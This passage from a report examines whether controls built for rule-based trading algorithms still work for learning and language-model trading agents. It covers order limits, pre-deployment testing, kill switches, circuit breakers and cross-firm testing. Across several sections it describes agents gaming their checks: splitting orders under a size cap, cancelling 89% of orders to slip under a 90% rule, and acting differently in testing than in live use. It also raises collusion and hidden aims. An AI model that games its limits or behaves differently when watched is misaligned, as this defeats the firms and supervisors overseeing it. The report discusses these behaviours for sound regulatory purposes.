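| Say how and when orders are filled | 47 |

Each omission tends to make a strategy look better than it is. For example, a hypothetical agent that replaces its whole portfolio every day and gains 0.05% a day before trading costs would gain 12.5% over 250 trading days, before compounding. If trading costs were 0.08% a day, it would lose 7.5% instead. A firm that relied on a study that left out these costs would deploy the agent expecting a profit and lose money.

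The third precaution matters because a list of today's large companies leaves out those that went bankrupt. An agent that buys falling shares from such a list will seem good at picking recoveries, since every company on it survived. A supervisor could also wrongly conclude that an agent that buys every dip steadies the market, because the data omit shares that never recovered.

None of these precautions would show how trading by many agents affects a single market, so researchers still have to study that in simulations such as Kohli's.

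### Faster reactions to the Federal Reserve

If language models already influence large markets, prices might react differently to text. IMF staff looked for this in the market's response to the minutes of the Federal Reserve's policy meetings, which are long, complex documents that investors search for hints about interest rates. They divided the S&P 500's move in the first 45 seconds after each release by its move over the first 15 minutes. For example, a rise of 0.1% after 45 seconds and 0.4% after 15 minutes gives a ratio of 0.25. A negative ratio means the index first moved in the opposite direction to its 15-minute move.

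The IMF compared 15 releases from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented in 2017 with 15 from after. In the later group, the index's first moves better indicated where it would stand 15 minutes later. Frazier quotes the IMF as finding that the first moves in the earlier group looked unrelated to the later ones.

The timing is at least plausible, since a fast language model could read the minutes and pass a signal to a trading program within 45 seconds. Few people could read them that quickly.

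But the comparison cannot show that language models caused the change. The dividing date is when Vaswani and co-authors published a research paper in 2017, but generative AI spread through finance only after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. If the 15 releases after the dividing date were spread evenly up to the IMF report, about 11 came before ChatGPT. Other things also changed after 2017, including ordinary text-scanning programs, the speed of trading systems and the amount of news about interest rates in the minutes.

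The staff also kept only releases after which the index had moved by more than 0.2% in 15 minutes, and the samples are small. For example, if the first move had matched the later direction in 11 of 15 cases, coin tosses would do at least as well about 6% of the time. Making a small part of the 15-minute move early on is not a sign of quick reading either. Even if prices moved at random, the index would on average have made 5% of its 15-minute move after 45 seconds, because 45 seconds is 5% of 15 minutes.

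Outages at language-model providers would allow a stronger test. If the market reacted more slowly to text whenever a widely used model was offline, but as fast as usual to numerical news, then language models probably speed up its reaction to text. That is usually a benefit, because prices take in information sooner. The result would matter for market stability only if the models also misread the same passage in the same way.

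The IMF also looked for signs of AI in how often funds trade. Exchange-traded funds run by AI replaced far more of their holdings each year than other funds, and three sample funds traded more during the market turmoil of March 2020. That would be worrying on a large scale, because traders who all adjust their portfolios in a crisis add to trading volume when liquidity is short. But higher turnover does not show whether the funds were buying or selling as prices fell. The IMF chapter also cites Chen and Ren, who found that mutual funds using AI traded less than those with human managers. Because funds can use AI to trade more or less, a change in trading volume does not show whether AI caused it.

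### Whether agents have disrupted a market

Officials describe market disruption caused by AI agents as a possibility. Breeden said that agents which respond alike to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility under stress, especially if their objectives drift from the original ones. She named no case where this had happened. In October 2024, IMF staff judged that the risks to financial stability from AI in capital markets appeared contained. They also cited well-documented cases of people manipulating markets with false information created by AI, but the AI did not do the trading in those cases.

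Commentary can overstate the evidence. Frazier wrote that the IMF report leaves "little doubt" that AI is contributing to more volatile markets. But the IMF chapter calls the net effect on stability "highly uncertain" and sets out a favourable and an unfavourable scenario. It also reports that sudden price jumps in individual US shares became rarer between 2007 and 2024, while algorithmic trading was growing.

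No one has shown that the precedents Frazier cites involved the new agents. The selling program in the Flash Crash followed a rule that its users had chosen. Analysts attributed the pound's 6% overnight fall in October 2016 to algorithmic trading, but the transformer did not exist yet. The rush to buy Lyft shares in 2024 is recent enough for language models to have played a part, but Frazier attributes it only to "trading algorithms", and a simple program that scanned the announcement for a number would have made the same mistake.

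In the Lyft case, the price chart would look the same whether the buyers used keyword rules, trained networks or language models, so an agent's role could go unnoticed. To find out, investigators would need to know which accounts traded first, what software ran them and, for a language model, its version, its prompt and the text it had read. The staffs of the CFTC and SEC took almost five months to publish their findings on the Flash Crash, even though they had full trading records and the selling algorithm followed a simple rule. A firm that kept no copy of its agent's prompts might be unable to explain afterwards why the agent bought.

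A lack of incidents so far would also be weak evidence of what would happen if agents managed much more money. If most of them still do research, and those that trade hold accounts of a few thousand dollars, markets have not yet been through a crisis with many agents selling.

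## Whether controls built for rule-based algorithms still work

Markets have not yet been through a crisis with many agents selling, but the controls that would have to contain one already exist. Regulators wrote most of them with rule-based algorithms in mind. Some check individual orders, some govern how a firm tests and stops its programs, and some halt a whole market. They all rely on assumptions about the trader, some of which fail for learning and language-model agents.

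### Limits on orders

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010 and later enforced it against Knight Capital. It applies to brokers that send orders to US exchanges, for themselves or for customers. The broker's systems must reject an order that would take the customer or the broker past a credit or capital limit set in advance. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes because the price or size is out of bounds or they repeat earlier orders. The broker must keep these checks under its own control and review them at least once a year.

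The checks use only the order and the account it comes from. An order for 50,000 shares breaks a 10,000-share limit whether a written rule, a table of learned values or a language model produced it. The SEC's requirement that brokers keep control of the checks also suits learning and language-model agents, although the SEC had in mind customers who connect their own software to a broker's systems. An agent cannot argue with a limit, or learn to switch it off, if the limit runs on a system it cannot reach.

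Firms can build the same separation into their own software. Members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium, a forum of people from banks, technology companies and universities that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set up in 2025, discussed this in June. They thought the techniques for keeping a language model's reasoning apart from the actions it can trigger were increasingly well established, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). In DX Terminal Pro, for example, a layer of ordinary code checked every request. The SEC rule did not require the developers to add this layer, because the rule binds brokers and the agents traded cryptocurrency without one.

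The level of the limit is harder to choose. For a rule-based program, a broker can work out the largest order it should ever send and set the limit just above that. Nobody can derive that number for an agent, so the firm has to base the limit on the loss it can bear. A firm that can afford to lose $2 million and wants to survive a 10% price move should cap the agent's position at $20 million, whatever the agent usually does.

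A learning agent will also adapt to its limits. If the broker rejects every order above 5,000 shares, such orders earn nothing, so the agent may learn to send several orders of 4,900 instead. The cap on each order then doesn't reduce how much the agent trades, and only the cap on its total position restrains it. A language-model agent may react faster, because the rejection can appear in its next prompt and the model can then split the trade into smaller orders or choose a similar stock.

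Limits on losses can make agents behave more alike. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, argues that trading algorithms need internal stop limits, which force them to cut their positions after a certain loss. But in *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) also warns that similar risk-management and stop-loss practices can trigger correlated selling, and gives flash crashes as a precedent. In Kohli's simulation, the worst falls were smaller when the agents' risk rules varied, which supports the warning. If a regulator prescribed one stop-loss level for every agent, it would protect each firm but make the market more fragile.

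### Testing before deployment

Since 2018, firms that trade by algorithm in the European Union have had to follow a technical standard called RTS 6. Before a firm deploys or substantially updates a trading algorithm, the firm must test it in an environment separate from live trading. The tests are meant to ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working in stressed markets. Someone designated by senior management must approve the release, and the firm must initially limit what the algorithm can trade. Firms also review their systems every year and stress-test them at twice the highest volume of messages and trades in the previous six months.

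This procedure relies on the algorithm staying the same between updates and on the firm knowing when an update happens. A frozen learning agent meets both conditions, but an agent that keeps learning changes continually, so it is unclear what counts as a "substantial update". Suppose an agent sells 200 shares in response to a certain price fall when the firm tests it, and further learning raises that number by 2% a day. No single day's change looks substantial, but after 100 trading days the agent sells about 1,450 shares in response to the same fall. A firm could catch this by replaying the same set of market situations every week and comparing the agent's decisions with those of the version that passed the test.

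Hall describes two ways in which learning can invalidate earlier test results. In "catastrophic forgetting", a neural network that adjusts to new information overwrites relationships it learned earlier. In "opponent shaping", other agents influence how an agent learns, so a change in a competitor's behaviour can change its own. He concludes that testing has to continue for as long as the agent trades.

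A language-model agent may change because its vendor updates the model. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, members said that firms have limited control over these updates, which often come at short notice, and little information about how a model's performance changes. Some saw this as a source of correlated risk, because one update reaches many firms. In June, members added that a single system may contain several models, any of which can change independently, and recommended testing the whole system as well as its parts.

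Retesting can be quick. At 30 seconds a run, testing each of ten market scenarios 299 times would take only about 25 hours. If no errors occurred, that would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the error rate in each scenario was below 1%. The bigger obstacle is that a firm cannot retest after a change it does not know about. Running the model on its own computers would solve this, since nothing would change unless the firm changed it. However, a survey by the consortium's members of their own professional network suggested that firms rely more on models hosted by vendors.

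UK regulators could in principle oversee the vendors' services to financial firms if the Treasury designated the vendors as critical third parties. MPs on the Treasury Committee urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. Breeden (2026) replied in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that no company had been designated as of the previous December, but that preparations were advancing. The regime is aimed at failures and disruptions of service, so it might not cover an update that leaves a model running but makes it trade differently.

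Even an agent that never changes can be hard to test. Hall cites an image-recognition example in which researchers altered a picture of a panda too slightly for people to notice, yet a neural network confidently labelled it a gibbon. He asks whether a tiny change in market prices could similarly turn a "buy" into a "strong sell". Rule-based programs also have thresholds, such as a price at which they start selling, but a tester can find these in the code and try prices on either side. With a neural network, tests at prices of 100.00 and 100.10 do not establish what the agent will do at 100.05.

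Hall therefore wants testers to search for inputs that make an agent misbehave and to train agents against them. He also wants tests in simulated markets that contain other agents, and stress tests that look for hidden aims, such as a readiness to amplify a shock because stress is profitable. The annual RTS 6 test with doubled volumes checks whether a firm's systems can cope with heavy traffic, so a program can pass it while making the wrong trades.

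Breeden also cites evidence that some models behave differently in testing than in use. Two years earlier, Hall had raised the related problem that a firm would need to find out whether an agent values compliance or merely avoids getting caught. Firms don't face this problem with a written rule, which can't distinguish a test from a live market unless its programmer gave it a way to do so.

Limiting where the learning happens can keep the old tests useful. Hall suggests using neural networks to find trading signals and feeding them into simpler, more predictable algorithms, which he understood to be current practice in 2024. The standard tests then cover the program that sends the orders, but not whether the signal is sound. In his view, a manager who chooses a more complex engine takes on the added risk and cannot excuse a failure by arguing that a simplified explanation of the model had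 predicted something else.

### Kill switches

RTS 6 also requires a firm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. The firm must be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Its monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.

A kill switch works on any program if somebody recognises the problem in time. Comparing incoming with outgoing orders would have caught Knight's fault, but no such check exists for an agent that decides for itself what to trade. An unusual burst of selling could be a malfunction or a sensible response to news, and the firm's supervisor has no written rule to check it against. The consortium proposed that firms work out in advance which types of failure to expect, which signals would reveal them, the minimum evidence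 needed to diagnose them, and which controls would contain them.

Speed makes it harder to recognize a problem in time. Suppose an agent sends one order a second, an alert takes five seconds and a person needs a minute to decide whether to stop the agent. By then it has sent 65 orders, worth up to $32.5 million if the limit is $500,000 per order. The kill switch stops the trading, but the limits determine how much the agent can trade before then. Consortium members worried in February that agents could shorten decision times enough to challenge both kill switches and circuit breakers.

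Some of them also doubted that stopping a system is always safe. Their example was a switch that shuts off one system and, as a side effect, blocks payments across the financial system. Stopping a trading agent can also be risky, because cancelling its orders leaves the firm with whatever the agent has already bought or sold. If the agent has bought $40 million of shares but not yet sold the futures meant to offset them, the firm is exposed to a market fall. A rule-based program could leave the firm in the same position, but its owner could read the rule and complete the plan by hand.

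Switching off agents can also remove buyers. A few agents that buy as prices drop can keep a small shock from growing into a deep fall, but not if their owners all switch them off during the drop. A firm deciding whether to stop its own agent has no reason to consider this effect on the market, and may not know that other firms are about to stop theirs.

Breeden suggested that simulations could explore guardrails for the whole market, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". A switch aimed only at a faulty model would need information that regulators may lack. The RTS 6 requirement ties an order to a firm's algorithm, but not to the foundation model underneath. If an update by one provider caused agents at 40 firms to misread the same announcement, a supervisor would have to ask each firm which model it used,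 or stop everyone from trading. The Financial Policy Committee has identified part of this gap. Firms will need to establish which system initiated a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

### Human approval

Breeden told central bankers at an ECB forum in June that relying on human approval for every action by an agent "is unlikely to be realistic", though firms often present keeping a "human in the loop" as the safeguard that makes the others less important. A person checking one agent that makes one decision a minute would have 60 seconds for each trade, but a person checking 100 such agents would have 0.6 seconds. Even with more time, a person shown only recommendations that look reasonable will tend to accept them, so their approval would not reduce crowding.

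At their February meeting, consortium members expected human oversight to come under strain as firms move agents from back-office to market-facing roles. One member thought errors could become so hard to detect that firms would have to monitor a system's individual components in real time instead of checking only its output. At the June meeting, members suggested using wargaming more where human approval is impractical. In wargaming, people simulate adverse events to see how systems respond.

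For now, most agents appear to have limited authority. Business Quarter reports on an October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, in which 80% of the firms that completed the full survey used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. Agents that could act within defined restrictions were used by 46%, agents with conditional autonomy by 22%, and agents with broad autonomy by only 2%. The survey covers every function of a financial firm, so these figures are not specific to trading. Still, nearly half of the firms rely on restrictions, rather than a person's approval of every action, to control some of their agents.

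### Market-wide circuit breakers

US stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20% they close for the day. Individual shares have their own price limits and shorter pauses, which regulators introduced after the Flash Crash. Like order limits, halts apply to every trader, however it makes its decisions.

Restarting is different, because a halt helps only if traders use the time to reconsider or if new buyers arrive. An agent that observes only prices and its own holdings learns nothing during a halt. Like a simple rule, it may come back under more pressure to sell. A TWAP program selling 6,000 shares in half an hour has 4,000 left after ten minutes. If the market then halts for 15 minutes and nobody extends the deadline, the program has five minutes to sell the rest, or 800 shares a minute instead of 200. A learning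 agent might do better, but only if it had learned how from halts in its training, and real market-wide halts are rare. The US had four in March 2020, its first since 1997.

A fifteen-minute trading halt gives a language-model agent enough time to read the news and revise its plan, whereas the five-second pause of May 2010 would have ended before most models finished a single decision. But if many agents share a model and read the same news during the halt, they may all revise their plans in the same way and send their orders together when trading restarts.

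Traders can also anticipate a halt. In January 2016 China's stock exchanges introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% move and closed the market after 7%. It closed the market on two of its first four days, and regulators suspended it that week. Many observers blamed traders who rushed to sell while they still could. A learning agent could learn to sell early as the threshold approached, without being programmed to, if its simulator included halts and penalized it for being unable to sell.

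Circuit breakers react to sudden price moves, so some damage would never trigger one. Participants at the consortium's June meeting distinguished contagion that unfolds within minutes of a provider outage from errors that spread gradually across firms and become apparent only when somebody compares them. If agents at 50 firms all overvalued the same kind of company by a little more each month, prices could drift far from value without any single day looking unusual.

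### Writing the rules into the agent

These controls all act on an agent from the outside, but Hall also considered whether an agent could learn to follow the rules. He pointed to 2022 work in which Anthropic trained a language model to assess its own answers against written principles, called a constitution, and he suggested that regulators or exchanges could require trading agents to incorporate their rulebooks. He was not sure that a mandate was necessary, because managers are already responsible for keeping their algorithms within the law. Firms would have to adapt the rules to their own models, correct any mismatch they found, and keep reinforcing the rules so that the model did not forget them.

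This suits language models better than learning agents. A model that reads English can in principle apply a rule against misleading orders to a case that nobody foresaw. But models took more risks under pressure in Sakib and colleagues' experiment, which is a reason for caution. A trial-and-error learner needs the rule expressed as a number in its reward. If the developer penalises it for cancelling more than 90% of its orders, it may learn to cancel 89%. Hall argues more generally that an agent will target whatever its reward measures, even when the measure only stands in for something else.

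Breeden wants simulations to explore whether agents' objectives could also include public policy aims. For instance, an agent's reward could include a penalty for selling into a falling market. A firm that added this penalty would earn less than competitors that did not, so firms are unlikely to adopt one unless regulators require it of everyone.

### The debate over whether AI is different

In February, some members of the consortium asked whether AI-driven scenarios pose new risks compared with algorithmic trading in general. Others pointed to non-determinism (the same input can produce different outputs) and to effects of scale that traditional programs do not have. The disagreement reappeared over whether special controls for novel uses of AI fit the principle of technology neutrality, under which regulators judge activities rather than the tools behind them. Members noted that aims such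 as financial stability apply regardless of technology, but participants in the workshop on novel uses thought that some higher-risk ones might need their own controls, including circuit breakers designed for particular systems.

Each side is right about some of the controls. The sceptics have a point about order limits and market halts, which would stop a badly behaved agent for the same reasons that they stop a badly written rule. Non-determinism matters mainly for testing, where passing a test once establishes little, and for diagnosing a fault during a crisis. Scale matters for vendor updates, because one company's model update could change how hundreds of trading firms interpret news on the same morning, which no ordinary software change at one company would have done. In June a member questioned whether complexity alone should make a system high-risk, given that firms have long used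 complex models, but accepted that unpredictable outputs are a distinct challenge.

These are opinions rather than findings. The minutes include no data on trading and do not attribute remarks to individuals. Most of the members work for firms that sell or use AI, which gives them practical knowledge and perhaps a reason to prefer lighter rules, although several of their doubts concern safeguards that firms rely on.

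### How supervisors' views have changed

The Bank's officials have grown more concerned, mainly about what agents may do next. Hall presented his 2024 speech as a thought experiment and said that nothing he saw in the market matched it yet. *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, by Les Commons, reports that in October 2025 he told MPs the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets. Breeden's letter of April 2026 said much the same about generative and agentic AI, but warned that risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". The Financial Policy Committee asked the Bank and the FCA for further work on agents in payments and financial markets.

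The Bank of England's warnings were sharper by November. Hall gave a talk titled *Principals and Agents* on 11 November (Bank of England, *Speeches*). The next day, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported his warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, said that recent incidents had further shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them. It linked this difficulty to cyber and operational risk, but the committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited.

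The authorities differ more over what kind of rules would help. The FCA's chief executive said in June that in some areas "traditional rule-making simply won't work anymore", as quoted in Berchem's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*. He added that other areas would still need detailed rules, and order limits seem to be one of them. On 10 June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI. Business Quarter describes 12 practices in areas including management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. Such practices help a firm run its own systems well, but they do less to address the Financial Policy Committee's concern that agents could amplify market stress even when each works as its owner intended.

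### Testing several firms together

The consortium's workshop on contagion proposed that supervisors ask whether the wider system can observe, test and contain the behaviour of firms' systems, instead of whether each firm can deploy them safely. Members thought testing for contagion could require an exercise across firms.

In a hypothetical case, twenty firms each run an agent that sells $5 million of shares for each 1% the market falls, or $15 million after a 3% fall. If every million dollars of sales lowers prices by 0.015%, one agent's selling has a gain of 0.075 in the feedback formula, and a firm that tested its agent alone would correctly find it harmless. Together the agents have a gain of 1.5, well above the level at which selling stops dying out. A supervisor could discover this by having every firm test its agent on the same price fall and adding up the sales, without seeing anybody's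 code or prompts.

One round would not be enough, because agents respond to one another's trades. The Bank has run a stress exercise for the whole financial system in several rounds, with market participants learning of each other's actions and responding. Breeden says that AI makes such work more important. Supervisors could run many more rounds with agents than with people, but they would have to repeat the exercise after major model updates, and firms would have to agree to take part. Voluntary reporting on agents' outputs, which the consortium suggests, would be a smaller step in the same direction.

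Central banks are starting with simulated firms. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) announces a joint project by the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The project will place language-model agents in a simulated market as portfolio managers and compare their decisions with those of rule-based managers under the same conditions. The researchers want to know how the agents interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more similar or more different. A project outline, BIS's *Project Logos*, adds that they will also examine whether agents amplify stress and try out interventions.

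The comparison with rule-based managers is valuable because most laboratory studies compare language models with people or with theory. If both groups sold together under stress, the cause would probably lie in the market or their shared constraints. If only the language-model managers did, the next step would be to vary the model and the prompt. The project does not cover agents that learn by trial and error or the very fast trading that circuit breakers were built for. According to the outline, the project will produce a proof-of-concept report. Business Quarter reported in November that the work was continuing and gave no results, and the project's web page, last updated on 4 June, still lists it as ongoing (BIS, 2026).
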